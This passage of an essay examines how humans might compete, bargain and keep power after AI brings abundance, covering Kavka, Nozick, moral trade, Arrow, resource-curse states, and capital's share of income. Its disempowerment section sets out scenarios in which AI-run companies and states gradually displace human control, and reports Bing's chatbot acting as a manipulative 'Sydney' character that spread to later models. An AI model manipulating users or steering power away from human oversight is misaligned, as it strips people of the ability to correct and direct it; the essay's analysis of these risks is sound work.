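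In 1875 Karl Marx described a higher phase of communism, made possible by plenty, whose motto would be "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". In *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2009) criticised Marxists for relying on abundance as a "technological fix". In his view, they were reluctant to give up the idea that people own themselves and their talents. If a skilled worker is entitled to everything she produces, taking some of it for a disabled neighbour looks like theft. With enough for everybody, nobody has to take anything from her, so Marxists could avoid asking what people owe one another.

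Musk's forecast of abundance is open to the same criticism. If abundance arrives late, or the owners of the machines keep it, people will need the theory of fair shares they hoped to do without. Marx may have relied on abundance less than Cohen thought. On another reading, production has to be reasonably high but need not be limitless, and people share mainly because they find fulfilment in productive work. That version would be hard to apply to a world where machines did the producing.

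### Would good people still need a government?

James Madison wrote in 1788 that no government would be necessary if men were angels. Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, disagreed. By a government he meant a body that claims the sole right to use force and is strong enough to uphold that claim. His argument has five steps:

1. Morally perfect people always try to find out what is right and to do it, but their knowledge is limited. They can therefore disagree about what justice requires without being at fault.
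2. Some of these disagreements are practical, so the two sides cannot both act on their beliefs.
3. Many people would compromise, but some may sincerely rank another value above agreement. Kavka calls a person who will settle only on their own terms an "uncompromiser".
4. Uncompromisers win their disputes with people who compromise. Others copy what works, or learn it from those who have succeeded, until most people refuse to compromise and disputes go unresolved.
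5. A government can break the deadlock because it can force both sides to keep to a settlement, and each side knows that the other faces the same threat.

None of these steps involves scarcity. The fourth is the most doubtful. Suppose two people dispute something worth 10. If both compromise, they get 5 each. If only one refuses to compromise, that person takes all 10. If both refuse, they reach a deadlock worth 1 to each. Refusing is then the better choice whatever the other person does, so it spreads until everyone refuses and gets 1. But if each side lost 5 in a deadlock, refusing would stop being the better choice once half the population did it, and the two types would coexist.

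Kavka also considers "avengers", who refuse to compromise with people who have refused before. If nearly everyone is an avenger who recognises uncompromisers, a newcomer who always refuses will get a payoff of 1 from each dispute while the others get 5, so refusal will not spread. AI could help avengers by keeping reliable records of who has refused, though people would still have to agree on which offers counted as reasonable compromises.

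He rejects voluntary arbitration for the same reason he rejects voluntary compromise. People who rank a cause above keeping promises will either not promise to accept the arbitrator's decision or break the promise when the cause is at stake. Any body that forces them to accept the decision is in effect a government.

Brennan and Freiman think truly good people would not behave like this. In *Why not anarchism?* (2022), they argue that people who saw others founding a state to restrain them would realise they were acting badly, and stop. They also argue that a state would give zealots something new to fight over. An election would end the conflict only if the losing party accepted the result, and a party willing to do that could have accepted a vote without a state.

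Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* adds that Kavka's argument depends on a very unusual situation, in which good people may fight, others may stop them, and founding a state is the best way to stop them. These are serious objections to calling his uncompromisers perfect. The argument about elections is weaker, because a party that would ignore a friendly vote might obey a police force it could not defeat. People in a rich world would probably not be morally perfect anyway, and they would need some way to settle sincere disagreements even if nobody was greedy or poor.

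### Wants about other people's lives

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes how abundance might satisfy many value systems at once. Suppose most people want a future that fits common-sense morality, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would then get a future close to its ideal.

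This division works because the majority doesn't mind what happens in the other galaxies and the utilitarians can give up one galaxy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own life, from external preferences, which concern what other people have or do. Abundance can satisfy a huge variety of personal preferences, but external preferences can conflict no matter how much there is to share.

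Suppose one group wants to hold bullfights at home and another wants no bullfights anywhere. If each gets its own planet, the first group has what it wants, but the second does not. If the first group then spreads to 100 planets, each with 1,000 fights a year, the number of fights the second group objects to will rise from 1,000 a year to 100,000.

How much technology could help depends on why people object to bullfighting. Distance is enough for people who merely dislike having bullfights nearby. For those who care about the bull's suffering, a lifelike robot that felt nothing could solve the problem, provided the spectators would accept it. People who think it is wrong to enjoy watching a killing might object to the robot too.

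A society that ignored all preferences about other people's lives would also have to ignore the wish that nobody own slaves. To act on some of these preferences and not others, it would have to decide what counts as harm, and people with different values often disagree about that.

People's need for one another has helped limit some of these disagreements. Forethought points out that people with very unusual views have found it harder to trade and cooperate with others. Outside pressure can also change beliefs. In 1890, under pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

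If machines did all the work, a community could prosper without its neighbours as workers or customers, so it would have less reason to adapt to their values. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that advanced AI would remove frictions that have let inconsistent values persist without collapse. They may be right about some frictions, such as the slowness of human institutions. But AI could also make bargaining easier, and neighbours who no longer needed each other's labour might leave each other alone.

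### Children, digital minds and space

Parents often regard their children's upbringing as part of their own way of life, while outsiders may see each child as a separate person who never chose it. People who would let adults join a strict religious community might still want to stop it from keeping its children out of school. Asking the children later might not settle the matter. If parents could choose what their children would want, as MacAskill imagines, the children might grow up sincerely grateful for a life that outsiders considered abusive.

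Digital minds could cause the same kind of dispute on a much larger scale. Suppose a community runs a billion digital workers, considers them tools, and regards its use of them as a private matter, while a neighbouring community considers them people and their use slavery. Even if scientists learned exactly how the workers process information, the two communities might still disagree about whether that processing amounts to experience, or what kind of experience gives a being rights.

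The workers themselves might not help decide it. Forethought notes that makers could design digital minds that never complained and even enjoyed their servitude. In the past, people who suffered discrimination did much to end it through protests and strikes. Animals cannot organise like this, and people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day.

Hume thought that people would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist them, and that such creatures could own things only with people's permission. He also observed that Europeans had been tempted to see their relation to American Indians this way, and had stopped treating them even humanely. People who gain from treating others as inferior have a motive to believe that those others really are inferior.

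Space is large enough for many groups to have a region each, but some people care about what happens in all of it. One group might want most galaxies left wild, while another thinks leaving them without happy inhabitants would be a moral disaster. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a deeper disagreement over who should inherit the future. On a "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI successors might have none of what people care about today, even if the successors did nothing cruel. Others think a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge.

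The discussion raises the possibility that people with these views could trade. If the "humanity forever" group considered a galaxy of AI successors merely worthless, it might give up that galaxy in return for a secure home elsewhere. But if it considered the successors a danger or an abomination, it would want to prevent them from existing anywhere.

### Separate communities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people could form whatever communities they liked and anyone could leave. A community could be communist or monastic, and could impose rules on its members that a free country could not impose on its citizens, because the members had chosen to join. A central authority would mainly stop communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave.

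Nozick knew that his framework would not satisfy everyone. People who hope to persuade the world to adopt their ideal can live within it, but those who want to force everyone into a single pattern, whom he called imperialistic utopians, would oppose it. The opponents of bullfighting could accept the framework if they were willing to rely on persuasion, but they would have to tolerate the fights until persuasion worked.

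Leaving also has to be a real option. A member who has no money and speaks only the community's language may be unable to go. Abundance would help, since the authority could give everyone who left a house, an income and an AI interpreter. But the authority could not replace a family that refused to speak to them. It also could not guarantee a better place to go, because someone who wanted the same religion with one rule changed would need enough others who wanted that too.

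Nozick recognised that children are harder to fit into the framework, and thought they would somehow have to learn about the alternatives. A community might reasonably reply that its way of life would not survive if outsiders taught its children about every other one. The authority would then have to either overrule the parents or abandon the principle that everyone can make an informed choice.

A right to leave would not help a bull, or a digital worker designed to want to stay. The authority would have to decide who has rights and what counts as an attack before it could enforce anything, and those are among the questions that divided the communities.

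### Trading with people who disagree

Communities could also offer one another something in return for changing. The philosopher Toby Ord examined such deals in a 2015 paper on moral trade. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals than about poverty, and Paul, who has the opposite priorities. Greg could donate to an anti-poverty charity if Paul became a vegetarian.

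Suppose each man thinks his own change would do 3 units of good but require him to sacrifice 5, while the other man's change would do 10. Neither changes alone, because he would lose 2 overall. If both change, each gains 8 units by his own standards. Neither has to convince the other of anything, but each must trust the other to keep the bargain and must believe that the other would not have changed anyway.

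Opponents of bullfighting could pay a town to stop holding bullfights, but greater wealth wouldn't necessarily make this easier. If the townspeople have logarithmic preferences, so that they would give up the fights for a 10 percent increase in their wealth however rich they are, the price will rise in proportion to that wealth. If they already have everything they could want to buy, no payment will be enough, and their opponents will have to offer a moral concession instead. Payments could also encourage other towns to start bullfights in order to be paid to stop.

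Coordination would still be useful to people who lacked nothing for themselves, because some moral goals would still need many contributors. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a million people can each spend 1 unit on themselves, which is worth 1 to them, or on a cause they share. Each unit spent on the cause is worth 0.00001 to every one of them. Acting alone, they all spend on themselves, but if they all supported the cause, each would gain 10 instead of 1.

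Getting richer might not make people much more generous. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. They may plan to give more later, and much greater wealth might change their behaviour. But Forethought warns that new technology would give people new ways to spend money on themselves.

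Trade works best between people who want different things. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members had plenty of both. Two groups devoted to different gods may have similar values but little to trade if neither thinks a person can worship both. Each might make a deal more easily with environmentalists. Bargaining is also difficult when both sides have linear preferences and each has its own exact idea of the best use of matter, because any resources one side gives up are a full loss to it.

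Concern for others also gives extortionists more to threaten. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless an animal lover paid. Suppose groups use 99 percent of all resources to create happiness and 1 percent to carry out threats by creating suffering. If a unit of suffering is 100 times as bad as a unit of happiness is good, the total value is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. Forethought says it has not studied threats closely, and doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

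The arguments for compromise have still made MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and he still thinks most of the possible value will probably be lost.

### Would better reasoning end the disagreement?

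AI could help people settle the many moral disputes that are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If AI could forecast those consequences accurately, they might find that they already agreed about values.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to work out where guests on the Lex Fridman podcast differed about the risks of AI. On human extinction and job losses, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Values and definitions mattered much more on AI companionship. In one comparison, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI-companion company Replika, claimed that artificial companions had reduced loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this, but he doubted that a relationship with a machine was the kind of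 good that measurements of loneliness were supposed to capture.

The study covers the arguments that guests stated on one podcast, and they may have left out their real reasons. Still, it suggests that better evidence could resolve some loud disputes but barely affect others. Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk spent months in structured discussion and ended up only a little closer to agreement, even though they differed mainly about causes and forecasts. AI advisers might be better at bringing people to agreement, but people would have to trust them.

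Forethought doubts that reflection would lead most people to the same values. Nearly everyone now favours health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement may not last once people have as much of both as they can use. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might then want to become a mind in constant bliss with hardly any other desires, which someone who values the fulfilment of desires might see as a kind of death.

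People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in their values could grow as they do more. Two walkers who set off from the same spot at an angle of 10 degrees will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. This comparison assumes that nothing pulls people's values back together, but an objective moral truth might, if there is one and good reasoning can discover it.

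Forethought argues that even then, people might not act on what they discovered. The truth could seem alien to them, and they might refuse to listen to arguments for it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after years of ethical reflection they would give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers in the same way.

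If there is no objective moral truth, people have less reason to converge on the same values. Even if they all became utilitarians, they could still disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of mind should have them. Anyone who wanted to fill galaxies with the best possible experience would see filling them with a slightly different one as an enormous loss.

Past moral progress is only weak evidence against this pessimism. Many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, but people today judge those changes by values that the changes helped to form. Forethought also suggests that liberal values may have spread partly because they suited industrial economies that needed human workers. If so, the trend might not continue once economies no longer need those workers.

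Even a wiser judge would need a standard for deciding what people deserve. Hume thought that a ruler of infinite intelligence could give the most property to the most virtuous people, but that humans who tried this would destroy their society because everyone overrates their own merit. A superintelligence might correct people's vanity, but somebody would still have to decide whether courage deserves more reward than kindness.

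### What can a vote settle?

Majority voting cannot always settle conflicts between people with different values. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose whether to use a galaxy for wilderness, human settlement or digital minds. The first group ranks the options in that order. The second prefers settlement, then digital minds, then wilderness. The third prefers digital minds, then wilderness, then settlement. Two of the three groups prefer wilderness to settlement, two prefer settlement to digital minds, and two prefer digital minds to wilderness, so whichever use they choose, a majority would prefer another.

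In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
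- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem would still hold after superintelligence, but it doesn't show that people will fight or that every voting method is equally bad. People can accept a method they know is imperfect, as they do in every democracy. Majority voting also avoids cycles when the options lie along a line, such as from less to more wilderness, and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. The theorem also doesn't prevent groups from settling separate galaxies without a common ranking.

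The conditions also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the three groups score each option from 0 to 10:

| | Wilderness | Settlement | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third group | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 15 |

Settlement wins clearly. But if the third group, which prefers wilderness to settlement, falsely gives wilderness a 10, wilderness wins with 20. An AI that could measure feelings directly might expose the lie, but the groups would still have to agree on how to compare one mind's feelings with another's and whether the strongest feelings should count most.

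A result the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970 is more relevant to preferences about other people's lives. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides only what he reads, the libertine will read the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. They could sign a contract requiring the prude to read it, but somebody would have to check that he did.

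Majority rule can be much harder on minorities than this. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have made illegal. A hedonist could argue that these are the best goods money can buy. A future majority might similarly ban an experience that it cared little about but that a minority valued above everything else. A constitution could protect the minority by preventing majorities from banning private practices, but this would also protect the bullfights unless its drafters gave bulls rights.

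## Would people keep any power once their work is not needed?

People could keep some power after machines took over their work, but that power would have to rest on something other than their usefulness. Governments and companies now listen to people partly because they cannot function without them. If they no longer needed people, people might go on voting, bargaining and campaigning without affecting what happened. This is the second way human competition and coordination could stop mattering, and it could happen without a war, a coup or a hostile AI.

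### What gives a strike its force

Suppose a factory earns 100 a day, pays its workers 60, and earns nothing if they strike. The owner would rather pay them 70 than face a long strike. If machines could do the same work for 20 a day, the owner could keep 80 and would never pay the workers more than 20. If the machines cost 1, the workers could not get more than 1, even if all of them went on strike. They could still coordinate as well as before, but it would gain them almost nothing.

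Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. A president who ignored an election defeat might face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused to fire on a crowd that included their relatives. With full automation, a government could tax the output of machines, run its offices with software and use robots as soldiers and police. Using robots this way would also make coups easier.

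Governments look after people for reasons other than their usefulness. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and younger people care about them or expect to need pensions themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that people who stop working lose everything. But pensioners live in societies where most other adults still work, and no democracy has ever been able to run with almost none of its citizens working.

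### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to seize it. People influence society deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also influence it because the economy, culture and the state run on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

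A customer can buy coffee because strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and the customer's own money comes mainly from doing useful work too. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation between the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker calls it incredibly surprising that this share has held up through all the automation since the Industrial Revolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a human.) If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would make things for whoever still had money, including companies run by AI. Managers who insisted on checking every decision would lose business to those who let AI decide.

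In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people still grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful ideology could spread even if it ruined its human followers or had none. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily take on the same character.

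Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare its future with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

A democratic state could also keep its outward form. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Citizens could still vote, but they would find it harder to understand the government's decisions. Police with good enough forecasts could stop a protest before it began.

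Losses in one area would make losses in the others more likely. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules, which lets it replace more of them. Attempts to repair the damage may also backfire. Suppose a state collects 80 in taxes from its workers and spends 40 on them. If they all refuse to pay, the state loses 80. After automation, it collects 80 from machine-run companies and pays 60 of it to citizens who have no other income. The citizens are better off, but they no longer have any taxes to withhold, and the state would save 60 by stopping the payments.

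Aligning each AI system with its user would not prevent this. A thousand managers could each ask their own perfectly obedient AI to reduce the wage bill, and none of them would have chosen the combined result.

The argument is weaker on what people would do in the meantime. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is doubtful because people losing their jobs could still vote and, to some extent, strike to slow the change. But Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice what was happening or coordinate to stop it, and that those who resisted the pressure to replace humans would eventually lose out to those who didn't.

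Opinions on how likely the worst outcomes are vary widely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement is that there is a 50 percent chance humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result.

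### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from oil or minerals, with little help from their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares an automated economy with these "rentier states". A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more, while one that sells oil only needs enough people to extract and ship it. Economists call the poverty and slow growth common in such countries the resource curse.

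Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They expect taxes on AI companies to push other countries' shares towards those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

Dependence on oil doesn't determine how a country treats its people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each throughout that period. Both were desperately poor when those autocrats came to power in the 1970s. By 2010 Oman had cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9. Equatorial Guinea had cut infant mortality only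 from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers in such countries share wealth when they believe they need to in order to stay in power. If the sultan of Oman was generous because he feared a rebellion, the ruler of an automated society with a loyal robot army would have less reason to be generous.

Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Most of the countries now leading in AI income and investment would start from a better position than Equatorial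 Guinea did in 1971, though Drago and Laine warn that few states are as well run as Norway.

Critics of the resource curse theory question the small samples behind it and point to Botswana, Chile and Malaysia as countries that escaped the curse, according to *Resource Curse Revisited* (Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy, 2015).

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, and rulers still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too.

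### Who would own the machines?

People without useful work could still have money and influence if they owned the machines. A few months before the essay series, Laine argued under his pen name (L Rudolf L, 2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that AI which replaces workers would reduce society's incentive to care about people and make already powerful people more effective and harder to displace. By capital he meant factories and data centres as well as the money to buy them.

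Talent is currently hard to buy. Brilliant people are rare and hard for investors to identify, and some would rather follow their own ideas than take a salary. But anyone who could pay for the computing power could copy a brilliant AI. Rich people could then turn money directly into results, and gifted people without money would have nothing to sell. The version revised for the essay series gives the example of someone who might be powerful because their uncle once worked at OpenAI.

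Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that output goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of capital, whose share in rich countries has usually been between 20 and 40 percent. Whether that share rises or falls as capital accumulates depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Extra hammers are of little use without more people to swing them, so their owners earn less on each one and workers become more valuable. But a robot that can work without a person stays useful however many others there are.

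Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and companies respond by using 20 percent more equipment relative to labour, σ is 2. In a standard model with a constant σ, where K is capital, L is labour and c is a constant:

capital income / wages = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital's share starts at 40 percent. The table gives its share after capital per worker has grown and nothing else has changed:

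| Growth in capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.07% | 40% | 95% |

Most studies estimate that the economy's σ has been below 1 so far. Capital's share hasn't collapsed the way it does in the first column, because technology has also made each worker more productive. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI to raise σ above 1, after which capital's share would climb towards 100 percent.

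Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. In the last case in the table, output per worker grows about 175-fold and wages grow about 13-fold. Workers would be far richer than today but would receive only 5 percent of the economy's income, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

Most people own little capital, so they would gain little as its share of income rises. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machinery with underused workers.

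Albrecht (2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but thinks it could settle at 60 or 70 percent. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the machines' loss of value plus the return people want for waiting. If people want 4 percent a year for waiting, a machine that loses 8 percent of its value annually must earn 12 percent. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent a year, so a chip would have to earn 34 percent. Rapid progress makes machines better substitutes for workers, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner, which could stop capital from accumulating without limit.

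If Albrecht is right, people would keep considerable leverage, because a strike by workers who receive 30 percent of income would still damage the economy. His objection applies less to a superintelligence that could do every job more cheaply, since he agrees that labour's share of income would fall to zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people.

### Would the owners stay in control?

Today's owners might not keep their position either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. In the next such change, the entrepreneurs might be AI systems. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* predicted that humans' share of capital would fall to roughly zero because AI systems would know better which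 investments to make.

Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports a related objection from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who sees a contradiction in assuming that AI will dominate everything while property law stays the same. Shares are valuable because courts and police enforce shareholders' rights. If they stopped, the richest shareholder would be as powerless as anyone else.

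Ownership could instead become unusually durable. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano writes that there is a good chance that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives will have very long-lasting consequences. The two views differ on how well alignment works, and therefore on whether the people who own the first machines can also control the later ones.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people who aren't needed for production could also keep power through their ability to destroy things, which new technology may spread widely. They hope that societies can preserve enough of this power for people to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author was unconvinced. A biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and if the state were threatened, it would have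 a reason to keep its human population small and closely confined. Preserving this power would also conflict with almost everything governments would want to do to keep people safe.

### What would make anyone keep paying?

Public ownership could give everyone an income without wages. Suppose an automated economy produces ten times as much as today's, 95 percent of the income goes to capital, and a public fund owns a fifth of the capital. The fund's income would be 1.9 times today's output (10 × 0.95 × 0.2). But if the fund paid out everything while private owners reinvested, its share of the economy would shrink. Trammell and Patel also consider a state that owns all the capital and lets AI entrepreneurs compete to use it, so that prices would still guide production.

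Both versions assume that the government keeps paying people who can no longer threaten it. This is a commitment problem like the ones that cause wars. Workers who still have leverage could accept automation in return for a promise of dividends, but once the machines were in place, whoever controlled them would gain by breaking that promise. Drago and Laine mention a similar promise by OpenAI, which originally set itself up to share profits above a certain limit with the world. By the time they wrote, it was changing its structure to remove that limit.

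A fund that legally owned the machines would be harder to raid than a yearly budget, and voting shares held by individuals might be even harder to take. Both would still depend on someone to enforce ownership.

Taxing private owners instead would require countries to cooperate, because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but reinvests all the returns in the other country. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At 100 percent, this takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel add that the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and be able to ignore their sanctions. They have some hope that AI could monitor a global tax agreement and make its penalties credible.

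Cash may also be a poor substitute for a say in decisions. A standard economic theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient distribution by transferring wealth and leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) argues that if some participants were superintelligent, institutions would also have to be able to verify the outcome, and nobody could be secretly reshaping other people's preferences. Some rights to decide for oneself might have no cash equivalent, so the government would have to protect them directly.

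The owners might choose to be generous. If output grew 1,000-fold, they could give everyone today's average income with 0.1 percent of it. Forethought estimates that billionaires now give away about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn. At the same rate, owners in that economy would give away about 60 times today's output. They would not have to be forced to give, but generous owners would need protection from ruthless ones. The recipients would have no way to object if the gifts came with conditions or stopped.

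Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with an automated economy. A delegate could read every proposed law on its client's behalf and coordinate with millions of other delegates in a day. This would make people's votes more effective for as long as votes counted. But a delegate needs someone who is obliged to respond to it, as a lawyer needs a court whose judgments the other side will obey. It must also be loyal to its client rather than its manufacturer, which the client may be unable to check.

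The remaining proposal is to make AI systems obey laws that protect people. Governments could, for example, require human approval for important decisions or limit what AI systems may own. Robot soldiers could be more reliable than human ones if their designers made them refuse any unlawful order. But they would carry out a cruel order that was lawful, which some human soldiers would refuse, so this protection would depend on who could change the law or the robots' programming. Companies also have more reason to evade rules that cost them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to work mostly as stopgaps, because countries that refused to adopt them could end up with the strongest economies.

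Researchers disagree about how much that competition would harm citizens. At a workshop on societies after AGI in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own people. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, for instance when only two states compete. His result is less encouraging for a world with many rival states.

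David Duvenaud, who co-organised a workshop on post-AGI futures, said there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). He did not think anyone had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests would be respected after AGI. Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so he came to the workshop already worried, and few people had yet worked on the problem. He wished the organisers had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking was.

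## What would people compete and cooperate for if nothing depended on it?

People could still compete because they enjoyed the challenge, and cooperate because they wanted to do something together, even if machines could get the same result in a second. People already join amateur football teams and choirs for these reasons, but they usually also have jobs and families that need them. If machines had solved every practical problem and humans still made the important decisions, most people would have to find their reasons for doing anything in games, friendships and traditions.

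### Games in utopia

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people whose needs were all met would spend their lives playing games. His hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer instead of working and dies when winter comes. Suits reasoned that if people would choose games when they needed nothing else, playing them must be the best thing anyone can do.

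The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka explains the full definition in his part of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. Players pursue a goal that can be understood apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. They follow rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. They accept these rules willingly because the game would be impossible without them. Harvesting by hand would count as a game if a farmer left his machine in the barn for the sake of the challenge, but not if he couldn't afford a machine.

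The definition therefore covers much more than sport. One of Suits's utopians could order a house by telepathy but builds it himself because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka (2019) describes utopians making games of all sorts of activities that are now means to an end. Some pastimes still fall outside it. A woman learning the violin may want to make music herself and not care whether it is hard.

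Competitive games also require cooperation. Two chess players want to defeat each other, but neither can win at chess unless both keep to the rules. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes three ways Suits thought people could fail to do their part. Cheats pursue the goal but ignore the rules, triflers follow the rules without pursuing the goal, and spoilsports do neither. A player who wants a human opponent must also find someone willing, and machines couldn't make a neighbour want to play tennis even if they built everybody a court.

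In *Are there really games in Utopia?*, Erspamer and Ridge (2021) argue that Suits's account contradicts itself. He counts a method as inefficient only if it uses more of a limited resource than necessary. But he says nothing is scarce in utopia, so no rule there could make anyone inefficient, and by his definition nobody could play a game. Suits later suggested that games create their own scarcity, as poker does by limiting the deck to 52 cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this doesn't help. If a golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole, a utopian computer can put it there without using anything scarce. If the goal is to win at golf, the rules don't forbid a more efficient way to do it, because nobody can win at golf without following them.

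They favour Hurka's 2019 revision, in which players adopt the rules because they want a challenge. A hole in one is difficult however many golf balls a person owns. Games remain possible on this account, but they depend on difficulty, which people in a plastic world could remove by redesigning themselves.

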